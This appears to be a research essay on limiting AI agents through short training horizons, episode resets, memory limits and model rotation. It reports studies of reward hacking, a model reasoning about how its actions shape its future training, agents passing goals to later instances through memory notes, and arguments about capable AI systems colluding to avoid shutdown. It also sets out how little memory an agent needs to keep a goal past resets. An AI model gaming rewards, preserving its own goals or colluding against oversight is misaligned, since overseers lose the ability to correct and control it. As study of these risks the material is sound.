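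This task was small enough for the researchers to vary the horizon. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead delivered one box as intended, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with short horizons did worse, and a longer horizon was needed to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. The researchers could find that horizon because they already knew what the hack looked like, which the operator of a more capable agent might not know.

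At an intermediate horizon, training counts the actual rewards of the next *M* steps and uses approval for everything beyond them. Unlike a discount, which gives distant rewards less weight, this method excludes them after a fixed point. When *M* is greater than one, rewards beyond that point can still indirectly affect how an action is trained, because they help train later actions whose results can fall within the earlier action's horizon.

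*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the original researchers' released results for a neural-network version of this task. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%. MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behavior in 99.9% of cases. But the approval used in MONA's training came from exact knowledge of how the intended behavior would play out, which a real overseer would not have.

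Heath then tried approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behavior, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best run had no hacking but delivered one box as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilots, mostly with one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has learned to do almost nothing will not block the camera either.

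The hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues constructed approval differently. In a version of the loan task, they had a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, complete the task after the agent's first step, and they used its score as the approval. The decisions again depended on nationality. The agent had no reason to coordinate with its own later self, but it had an incentive to coordinate with the frozen model, whose responses it could learn to influence. The web agent's successor on Monday morning is also a fixed model with predictable responses. If the editor based approval on what that successor later achieved, Sunday's agent could learn to prepare the page for it despite the reset.

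Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves, though this rules out many good ideas. The overseer can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, as in the main experiments. A prediction market might do this better, but traders who foresee that a trick will score well could raise its price without anyone recognizing it as a trick. The method that depends most on outcomes is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards that.

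### What a short horizon leaves open

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each expected test and returns the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider such hacks easier to catch than multi-step ones. They advise making each step the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately, provided the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it. The web agent also still earns reward for its mild edits under a one-day horizon. The approval term could counteract this if the editor considered how the page would change over many edits and marked down the thirtieth mild one, but the protection would come from the editor's foresight, not the short horizon.

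A model can also behave far-sightedly without being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. A long-standing objection to myopic training is that training on approval can strengthen the same kind of planning as training on outcomes. If the editor approves edits according to how many clicks they will bring over the next year, the agent gets the most approval by working out which edits will bring the most clicks.

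The objection has a mathematical form. For any approval function *A*, there is a reward function that would lead a perfectly far-sighted agent to choose exactly the same actions:

*R* = *A*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* × (the highest approval available in the next state)

If today's edit has an approval of 4, the best edit tomorrow would have 5, and *γ* is 0.9, the equivalent reward is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. Adding the discounted 4.5 that the agent can collect tomorrow brings the total back to the original approval of 4. Whatever makes MONA safe must therefore lie in the approval. This equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its own training. If it could raise its future rewards by tampering, far-sighted training would give it much more reason to work towards doing so than myopic training would.

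Supporters of myopic training accept that it may not produce myopic thinking. They argue that it makes an overseer's small mistakes less dangerous. A slightly wrong reward for outcomes can make a disastrous plan the best one available, whereas under approval-based training the overseer would have to approve the steps that lead to the disaster. This helps when at least one step looks bad, but it helps less in a case like the furniture company's, where the editor approved every mild edit.

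Far-sighted approval might also instill long-range goals. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode, even if the training episodes are short. An editor who rewards an agent's edits for their usefulness over a year would be training it in roughly this way.

At least one recent model already considers what happens after an episode ends. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes this behavior in routine evaluations that did not mention training. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark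 and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect goals they did not want. Resetting the agent between episodes does not prevent this, because whatever training reinforces is in the weights when the next episode begins.

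### Selection from outside the episode

Developers may train every agent only on immediate reward but still choose between agents based on longer-term results. Suppose that twenty furniture shops each run a slightly different version of the web agent, all trained only on same-day clicks. At the end of every month, the supplier replaces the four worst performers with copies of the four best. A version whose early edits happen to improve results in the third week will spread, even though training never rewarded any edit for that later improvement.

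*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect in a simple game. At each step, an agent either cooperates or defects without seeing its earlier actions. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and the agents learned to do so under ordinary short-sighted training.

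The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's training still counted only the present reward. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both increased cooperation.

Agents cooperate partly because the outer process uses results from a longer period than the training inside it does. But cooperation also appeared when replacement took place after every step, which removes that difference. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because an agent's actions are correlated across steps. An agent inclined to cooperate now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is now receiving the benefit.

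One experiment used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, with no outer process and only immediate reward counted. The learner usually repeated its last action, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and most of its experience of defecting came just after it had defected, when the reward was -0.5. It kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It could not observe its previous action or leave itself a message, but it resembled its earlier self closely enough to cooperate with it. Copies of an agent before and after a reset resemble each other in the same way.

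In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

To reduce this cooperation, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. In the simple game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, although up to 20% remained in small populations with replacement at every step. It did not work well in the news simulation. A supplier could similarly send each web agent to a different shop every day, but the mixed results make it unclear whether this would help.

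### An agent in a sealed room

A stricter design isolates the agent from the outside world as well as limiting its goal to reward in the current episode. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only put text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the software ends the episode, giving zero reward for any remaining steps, and only then opens the door.

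BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are already fixed. Gaining money or influence there would therefore not increase that reward.

This agent remembers all earlier episodes but has no incentive to prepare for later ones, the reverse of an agent with long-term goals and no memory. At the start of each episode, it selects the most probable model of the world given everything that has happened so far, and plans with that model. It learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn more from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance of the mentor taking over falls towards zero.

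Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and the agent might come to believe that its true reward is whatever that memory ends up containing. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something, after leaving the room, that alters the stored reward. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this belief as well as it fits the truth.

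Their solution is to make such beliefs improbable from the start. Each world model begins with a weight proportional to *β*^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it needs to simulate events during an episode and *β* is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world while the door is shut should take more memory than keeping track of the room alone, so a small enough *β* should rule out the models that give the agent a reason to interfere outside. As *β* approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

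The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent's collection of possible models must include a perfectly accurate one, so the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The proof also assumes that every dangerous model that predicts accurately needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer only indirect evidence for this, from a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. No information may leave the room, and nobody may tamper with the computer. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, and the proof doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before it takes effect.

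Inside the room, the agent still gains by convincing the operator, and being correct helps it only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely correct this failure by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the previous answer.

The web agent could not work in such a room without changes, because its reward comes from visitors outside. It could instead write a new version of the page and have the operator score it before anyone else saw it. The operator's opinion would then replace clicks as the proxy. Because the agent remembers every earlier session, it would get steadily better at writing pages that this operator likes.

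## Limiting what the agent remembers

Resetting an agent leaves its persistent memory intact. If the web agent has a notes file, Monday's copy can read what last week's copy learned and any plans it wrote down. The operator could delete the file every Sunday, but then the agent would never build up knowledge of what its customers respond to. Limiting the memory is a compromise between keeping all of it and deleting it.

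### Five kinds of limit

An operator can control how large an agent's memory is, how long its entries last, which agents can read it, whether it is stored as text or as changes to the model's weights, and whether the agent may write its own entries. Each limit affects the agent's goals differently from its task knowledge.

| Limit | Effect on a goal | Effect on task knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Small size | Slight, because a goal can fit in one sentence | The agent loses more detail as the project grows |
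| Short lifetime | The goal disappears unless the agent copies it before it expires | The agent loses results that take a long time to collect |
| Separate memories | The goal stays with the agent that wrote it | Each agent has to learn the same lessons |
| Text only | People can read the goal and delete it | The agent can't store skills that are hard to put into words |
| No entries by the agent | The agent can't leave itself an explicit goal, but records of its actions may suggest one | Someone else has to supply the lessons, or the agent has to work them out again |

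Goals and task knowledge are not always easy to tell apart. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd argues that a new belief can change how an agent applies an unchanged goal. An agent that aims to be helpful and harmless to people would behave very differently if it stored the conclusion that some animals or AI systems count as people. For the web agent, "visitors who reach the order form rarely mind the delivery charge" looks like a useful fact about customers, but it is also a reason to hide the charge until they reach the form. Herd thinks it would be hard to block learning that changes an agent's values without also blocking learning it needs for its work.

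In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) suggest six questions to ask about any stored item: what permits it to influence an action, who may use it and for what, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether anyone can undo its effects, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference or a commitment to act. The note about the delivery charge might count as evidence when the agent writes it but function as a commitment a month later. Ding and colleagues found that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving such items than on governing or removing them.

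### A goal takes less room than a project

A memory of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible contents, so an agent can use it to distinguish at most 2ᵇ histories. Telling *N* histories apart therefore takes at least log₂ *N* bits. With one bit, the agent can record only which of two groups its history belongs to.

Even this strict limit does little to keep goals out of the agent's memory. Choosing one goal from an agreed list of a million takes 20 bits, about the space of three letters. A language model doesn't need a list because it can read a goal written as an ordinary sentence. "Keep the delivery charge off the first screen." takes 46 characters, or 368 bits at eight bits per character. If the model's weights already make it likely to follow a four-stage plan, two bits are enough to record the current stage.

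The web agent's records of its work take much more space than the sentence about the delivery charge. Suppose it keeps 300 characters on each edit, covering what it changed, when, and what happened to clicks. A hundred edits then take 30,000 characters. If the operator limits the memory to 1,000 characters, the agent can keep that sentence and the records of only three edits. It will probably repeat experiments that have already failed, but it will still know what direction its edits should take.

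OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, is a larger example. According to *Personality Self-Replicators* (Egg Syntax, 2026), the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes. OpenClaw's code repository contains about 8,000 files and 4.7 million words, or very roughly 28 megabytes. An agent maintaining that code could reread the files instead of memorizing them, but it would still need to remember which changes it had tried and why it had rejected some of them.

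A limit on memory size therefore harms the agent's work before it removes the goal. It may still stop a scheme that requires remembering many details, such as telling different customers different things and keeping track of who heard what. It is much less effective against a steady push in one direction, which requires almost no memory.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

A short sentence can fit in a small memory, but it may be lost if something other than the agent decides what to keep. When an agent's context gets too long, its software often replaces the older part with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects rules the agent received earlier in the same session.

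Chen ran nine tasks on seven models, with three repetitions of each. Each task began with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule while the full context remained. After one compression of the context, the models broke the rules 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule.

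Violations of rules specific to the organization, such as a $100 spending limit, rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, rose by only 6 percentage points. Models often refuse the more dangerous requests because of their training, so those refusals don't depend on what is in the context.

To test whether the missing rules caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rules 60% of the time when the summary left them out and never when Chen put them back. It never broke them in a long context without compression either, so length alone was not the cause. In a test that combined three summarizing models with three acting models, violations depended mostly on which model wrote the summary.

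Tighter limits made the problem worse. When Chen reduced the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compression also raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. Keeping only the most recent text produced a 38% violation rate, while a method that always kept the oldest message produced no violations, because that message contained the rule.

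Chen's remedy exempts the rules from compression and reinserts them word for word after each summary. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests. The models still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed. Rules also survived in the system message, the standing text that many frameworks do not compress.

At the furniture company, the editor might correct the agent on Tuesday, telling it to always show the delivery charge beside the price. By Thursday a summary may have dropped that rule, while the instruction to raise clicks is still in the standing instructions. An operator who limits memory would need to move such corrections into the standing instructions first. The 47 tokens also show how little text an agent would need to preserve a goal of its own if it wrote the summaries.

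### Entries that expire

An expiry date removes a goal only if the agent doesn't renew it. Suppose every entry lasts four weeks and the agent may write new ones. It has to copy the sentence about the delivery charge 13 times to keep it for a year. If it remembers 99% of the time, the sentence has an 88% chance of lasting the year. At 90%, the chance is 25%. Expiry therefore works better against a stray idea that the agent sometimes neglects than against a goal it consistently pursues.

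Copying 46 characters is also much less work than copying a hundred records. The agent would probably let most of its test results expire, and after four weeks it could no longer compare this spring's sale with last year's. If only the operator can renew entries, the goal is more likely to disappear, but someone has to read the memory and decide which entries the work still needs.

Deleting an entry may also leave its effects behind. The agent may have used it to write a newer entry that expires later and doesn't mention its source. Ding and colleagues therefore want memory systems to record where each entry came from and, when one is deleted, to delete everything derived from it.

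### How values could spread through shared memory

When several agents share a memory, one of them can influence all the others. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes how this could turn a rare tendency into a common one. In its example, an AI system occasionally notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but sometimes it leaves a note that makes later instances care more about the issue. Those instances add their own notes, and eventually the concern becomes strong enough to motivate serious action against the developer.

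According to the argument, an agent that wants to influence the distant future has a reason to pass that value on, because later instances that share it will help, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. Even if both values are equally rare at first, notes promoting long-term influence should become more common. The agent doesn't have to intend this, since a striking note may spread just because other agents keep retrieving it.

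An example with invented numbers shows how sharing memory between agents could spread harm. Suppose twenty furniture shops each run an agent for one session a week for fifty weeks. One session in a thousand produces a harmful note, and every agent that reads the note follows it. With separate memories, each shop has about a 5% chance of being affected during the year, so on average about one of the twenty is affected. With a single shared memory, there is a 63% chance that at least one session produces such a note, which then reaches all twenty shops. But separate memories also stop useful discoveries from spreading, such as which photographs sell benches.

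Redwood Research suggests using several independent memories, running some instances without memory, and deleting the memory at intervals. Deleting the memory lets the developer return the model to its state at release, when it was not badly misaligned. The developer could also ask the model to look for signs that misalignment is spreading, though a model that agrees with a harmful note might not report it.

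A commenter on the Alignment Forum argues that selection among text memories should be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, so ordinary use would be unlikely to produce power-seeking values if training didn't. The commenter adds that this is less reassuring if developers worked hard to prevent such values during training and did nothing afterwards. Redwood Research called the risk speculative in 2025 because nobody had seen a clear example. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) has since shown experimentally that later instances can adopt goals that earlier ones wrote to memory.

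### Text memory and weight changes

A developer can also let an agent learn by continuing to train its weights while it works. Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) argue in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that this is much more dangerous than text-based memory, especially when the weight changes are unbounded. They call changes unbounded when the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release.

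If the weights stay fixed and the agent stores what it learns as text, people can read its conclusions, notice when the same idea turns up in several agents' notes, and delete entries that change its behavior too much. Weight changes are usually much harder to interpret. They can also damage earlier safety training because no barrier separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this discards everything the model has learned since.

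The advantage of text is that the underlying model stays the same, so removing the text returns the agent to the version the developer tested. Text does not tightly limit how much the agent can remember, since fifty kilobytes is 400,000 bits, enough for about a thousand sentences like the one about the delivery charge.

Storing memories as text is only part of making them readable. In a companion essay on angles of attack for continual learning safety, Subramani and colleagues also consider whether people can tell how the agent finds a memory, whether they can detach the memory from the model, and whether the agent reasons about each memory in words before using it. Redwood Research warns that agents could hide a message in text that looks harmless.

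Even an honest entry may have effects that are hard to predict from reading it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini a written description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam then changed the description to make the agent brief and decisive, and let it store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. On a scale where the original agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness, the changed agent scored 7.0. After Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, it scored 5.4, so 68% of the change remained:

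(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This was a small test, with five tasks and another language model as judge. It had no condition in which an agent with the original description stored memories of the same users, so the memories may have preserved the users' preferences rather than the edited description. In either case, the agent did not return to its original behavior after its instructions were restored.

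One main objection to relying on text is that it may not be enough for the hardest work. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and colleagues quote the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI system that kept inventing new fields without human help would have to update its weights, because it could not handle centuries of new knowledge through its context alone. Subramani and colleagues think text may be sufficient for most office jobs, but they accept that agents limited to text might lose out to more capable competitors.

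The other objection is that text files are easy to copy. Egg Syntax estimates that everything an OpenClaw agent has stored, including its history and to-do list, is probably no more than a millionth the size of a large model's weights. Uploading it would take about a second on a slow home connection. A copy could then run elsewhere with the same goals and habits, although it would still need access to a language model. Subramani and colleagues accept that text is more dangerous than weight changes in this respect, but they worry more about values spreading through shared memories that nobody can read.

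### Keeping records but not conclusions

If an agent is not allowed to write its own memory entries, its software can still record what it did and what happened. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents do better with only these records or with both the records and the rules they infer from them.

An agent can infer a rule again after the operator deletes it. Suppose the web agent shortens a page in the week a sale begins, sees clicks rise, and writes "shorter pages get more clicks". It then shortens other pages, and some of those do well too. If the operator deletes the rule, the records of those pages remain, and the agent may infer the same rule from them. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

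They tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, adding to its memory while the model's weights stayed fixed. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on new tasks. They compared agents that kept raw records, inferred rules or both with their own design, which keeps only the records. Before each task, their agent either reads relevant records directly or uses them to write temporary guidance, which it deletes afterwards. These are the final results, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type.

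| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 40.6% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Inferred rules | 49.0% |
| Raw records and inferred rules | 49.3% |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with any kind of memory than with none, but adding inferred rules to the records lowered success by about four percentage points. On the science tasks, Llama-4-Scout did worse with both records and rules (7.2% success) than with no memory (9.4%).

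The winning design also learned which way of using its records worked best, so deleting the guidance doesn't explain its whole advantage. A more direct test compared deleting the guidance with saving it for later tasks, and saving it lowered the success rate in all four combinations of model and task. The rate fell most for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, from 54.7% to 26.7%, and least for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, from 96.0% to 92.7%.

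Checking the rules before storing them helped only in part. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules for a shopping agent that stored only rules, the agent's success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to the design with temporary guidance lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. In another test, on 30 tasks in simulated apps, correct rules raised success from 23% to 40% and deliberately wrong ones lowered it to 20%. That drop is about one task, so it is weak evidence that wrong rules do harm.

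Retrieving more records didn't always help either. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 86.0% of household tasks when it could retrieve one record, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. The agent also gave less weight to older results when choosing how to use its records. It did best when a result lost half its weight after about 350 further attempts. Success fell to 90.0% when halving took about 34 attempts and to 88.7% when results never lost weight, although an intermediate setting did worst, at 87.3%.

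An operator might therefore be able to stop an agent from storing its own conclusions without making it less useful. But Wang and colleagues measured task success and did not test whether an unwanted goal could survive in the records. The investment agents that kept buying polluting stocks seem to have copied a record of their own purchases. A web agent given only a list of its past edits could similarly keep making the delivery charge less prominent because the list shows many such edits.

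## Rotating among different models

Resets and memory limits don't change a model's weights, so a trained tendency to play down delivery charges returns every Monday. With model rotation, a tendency that only one model has affects the page only on that model's turns.

### Sharing out one model's habit

Suppose the furniture company uses four models in turn. One makes 60% of its edits in the direction of more clicks, and the other three make edits in each direction equally often. Working alone, the first model would move the page an average of 20 units in a hundred steps. In rotation it makes only 25 of the hundred edits, so the average drift is 5 units.

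A company that picked one of the four models at random and kept it would have a one in four chance of the 20-unit drift, so its expected drift would also be 5 units. Rotation therefore doesn't lower the expected drift if the company can't tell which model has the habit. It replaces a one in four chance of a large drift with a smaller drift that is almost certain. This helps if the page becomes misleading only after many edits in the same direction. If each edit does harm on its own, the expected harm is the same either way. If a single bad edit could ruin the company, rotation makes things worse, because the company is sure to use the model that would make that edit.

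Now suppose every model has some leaning, equally likely to be towards clicks or away from them. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two models' leanings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When *k* models take equal turns, the typical drift, as a share of what one model alone would typically produce, is

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *k*)

This formula ignores the random scatter of individual edits. It gives the following values.

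| Models in rotation | Unrelated leanings (*ρ* = 0) | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 81% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| 20 | 22% | 58% | 79% |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from four models to twenty hardly helps, and no number of models would bring the drift below 77%. The formula also assumes that leanings average to zero across all the models the company might choose. If most models lean towards clicks, which is likely when they all have instructions to raise clicks, rotation does not reduce that shared leaning.

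### What passes from one model to the next

A new model needs some account of the task to continue it. The handover normally includes the instructions, the unfinished work and a record of what earlier models did, and each can pass on the direction the work was taking.

The instructions give every model in the rotation the same proxy. The unfinished page makes some edits look more natural than others, as it does for an agent restarted after a reset. The record shows what previous models did and perhaps why. Most of the newer models that inherited GPT-4o mini's investment record did not fully correct its drift. A model can also pick up a goal from another model's notes.

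The operator could pass on only a table of edits and the clicks that followed, without the previous model's reasoning. But if the edits that hid the charge had the best results, the table would still give the next model a reason to make more of them. Leaving out the results as well would remove that reason, but it would also remove most of what the company has learned about its customers.

### Whether different models would cooperate

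The models described so far do not try to work together, but more capable ones might. Some researchers have argued that a group of very capable AI systems would inevitably collude and act as one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler argues that designers can readily avoid such collusion. He repeated the argument in a 2022 forum essay and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

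The argument concerns systems that answer questions at a superhuman level and might give deceptive answers to pursue their own goals. People could have several such systems check one another's answers, provided the systems didn't collude. Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder. The last column of the table applies these conditions to models taking turns on the furniture company's website.

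| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Models taking turns on one website |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Probably a handful |
| Some can collude without the rest | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Two models can move the page if the others don't move it back |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Different training but the same instructions |
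| Free communication | Limited channels | Each model can read whatever the others left on the page |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, limited view of others' actions | Repeated decisions, visible edits |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | No shared knowledge of them | Depends on what the operator tells them |

Drexler considers the conditions in the middle column practical and often desirable for other reasons. A developer who wants good answers will naturally use several different systems to propose them and others to criticize them. Any one critic might expose a deception. Developers also tend to limit the connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies.

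The condition about single decisions depends on how people use the models. In repeated dealings, participants can reward past cooperation and punish betrayal, which is how cooperation often survives between people who don't trust each other. A fixed model that answers separate problems can't do this, because its weights don't change between problems and it doesn't see its earlier answers or how the other systems responded. Drexler describes the result as a series of history-blind, single-move decisions. The web agents lose this protection because the page they read records everyone's earlier moves.

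Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to the 2022 essay with what he called the standard argument against the idea. He thought it hubris to imagine that people could get twenty much smarter entities to betray one another when all of them could do better by cooperating. Each might model the others' thinking, then cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. They would not need a shared history or any exchange of messages to do this, as long as they understood one another accurately.

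In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem with stated assumptions. He cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had asked for an explicit argument in 2015, and said he had still not seen one. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either way. He accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but doubted that current training methods could produce it. He added that fairly weak systems might well fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answered that such systems could still excel at bounded tasks in engineering and planning, and that people could use them to build defenses first.

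The researcher Adam Jermyn raised more practical doubts. Copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other, and nobody knows how to prevent this. Restricting communication will be hard when many models work over the internet. Language models also share a lot of knowledge, because developers train them on much of the text ever written. Drexler replied that one of his conditions might fail in these cases, but he had claimed only that some arrangements would work. Jermyn found that standard unhelpful, since people have to decide which approaches are likely to succeed.

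Drexler largely agreed that copies need care. He said that a system should treat several copies as a single source of information for some purposes, and that many roles call for models that are not copies. Some limits work even on copies. For example, copies without a shared clock can't time their actions together.

Other commenters disagreed about whether different goals would prevent systems from cooperating. Some argued that agents with far-reaching goals are rivals for control of the same world, so any alliance between them would be temporary. Others replied that such agents are not complete rivals. If control is worth 1 to each of two agents and being shut down is worth 0, a coin toss for control is worth 0.5 to both, so both would rather cooperate to avoid the shutdown. Similarly, a model that favors clicks and a model that favors newsletter subscriptions could both benefit from permission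 to edit more of the company's pages.

The number of models may matter as much as their differences. One researcher who finds Drexler's argument convincing thinks it depends on careful design and many systems, and that two very capable, unconstrained systems would almost certainly collude. That would be a reason not to alternate between just two models. But even if Drexler is entirely right, his argument covers only deliberate cooperation, and four models that know nothing of one another will still push the page in the same direction if they share a leaning.

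### How alike models' mistakes are

The best evidence on shared leanings comes from comparing models' wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers anyway.

Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

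Choosing models from different companies reduced agreement less than one might expect. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement, while the regression implies 13.5 points more when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy was associated with 5 points more agreement, compared with 6.6 for a shared company and 7.6 for a shared architecture. Operators therefore face a trade-off between variety and accuracy, though its size depends on the data.

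Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with up to twenty firms that each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm instead ranked them with a language model picked at random from a set of twenty, about 20% received none. Some firms picked the same model, and some applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole difference.

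Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also takes account of each model's confidence in its answers. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree about 65% of the time, mostly because both were right. If they actually agree 80% of the time, the similarity is about 0.42. Unrelated models score 0, and models that always give the same answer with full confidence score 1.

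The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a company would normally use as an agent. Preliminary results suggested that using a different architecture might not be enough to make models more diverse.

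However, models that share wrong answers can still have different aims. Two models could make the same mistakes about chemistry but have opposite habits when writing a sales page. Both leaderboard analyses covered multiple-choice questions, and the models in them are much weaker than the leading models at the end of 2026. Writing a page is closer to the creative tasks in a study by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim and colleagues cite. In that study, language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. This suggests that four models might well propose similar edits, but it doesn't show that they would all hide a delivery charge.

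### Bribery among strangers

Rotation can also weaken a model's reason to set up a trick for later steps, because its successor may not finish it. Organizations use the same reasoning when they move officials between posts to prevent corruption. The economist Klaus Abbink tested it in *Staff Rotation* (1999), a working paper that he later published as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

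The participants, mostly students in Bonn, played the part of a firm or a public official for 30 rounds. In each round, the firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer the official a bribe of up to 9 talers. An official who accepted received three times the bribe, but there was then a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose their earnings. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants.

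An official who cared only about money in the current round would keep the bribe and decide honestly. Bribery therefore depended on trust, which is easier to build with a regular partner. In one version the pairs stayed fixed, and in the other the software matched firms and officials at random every round.

| | Fixed pairs | Random pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers | 43.7% |
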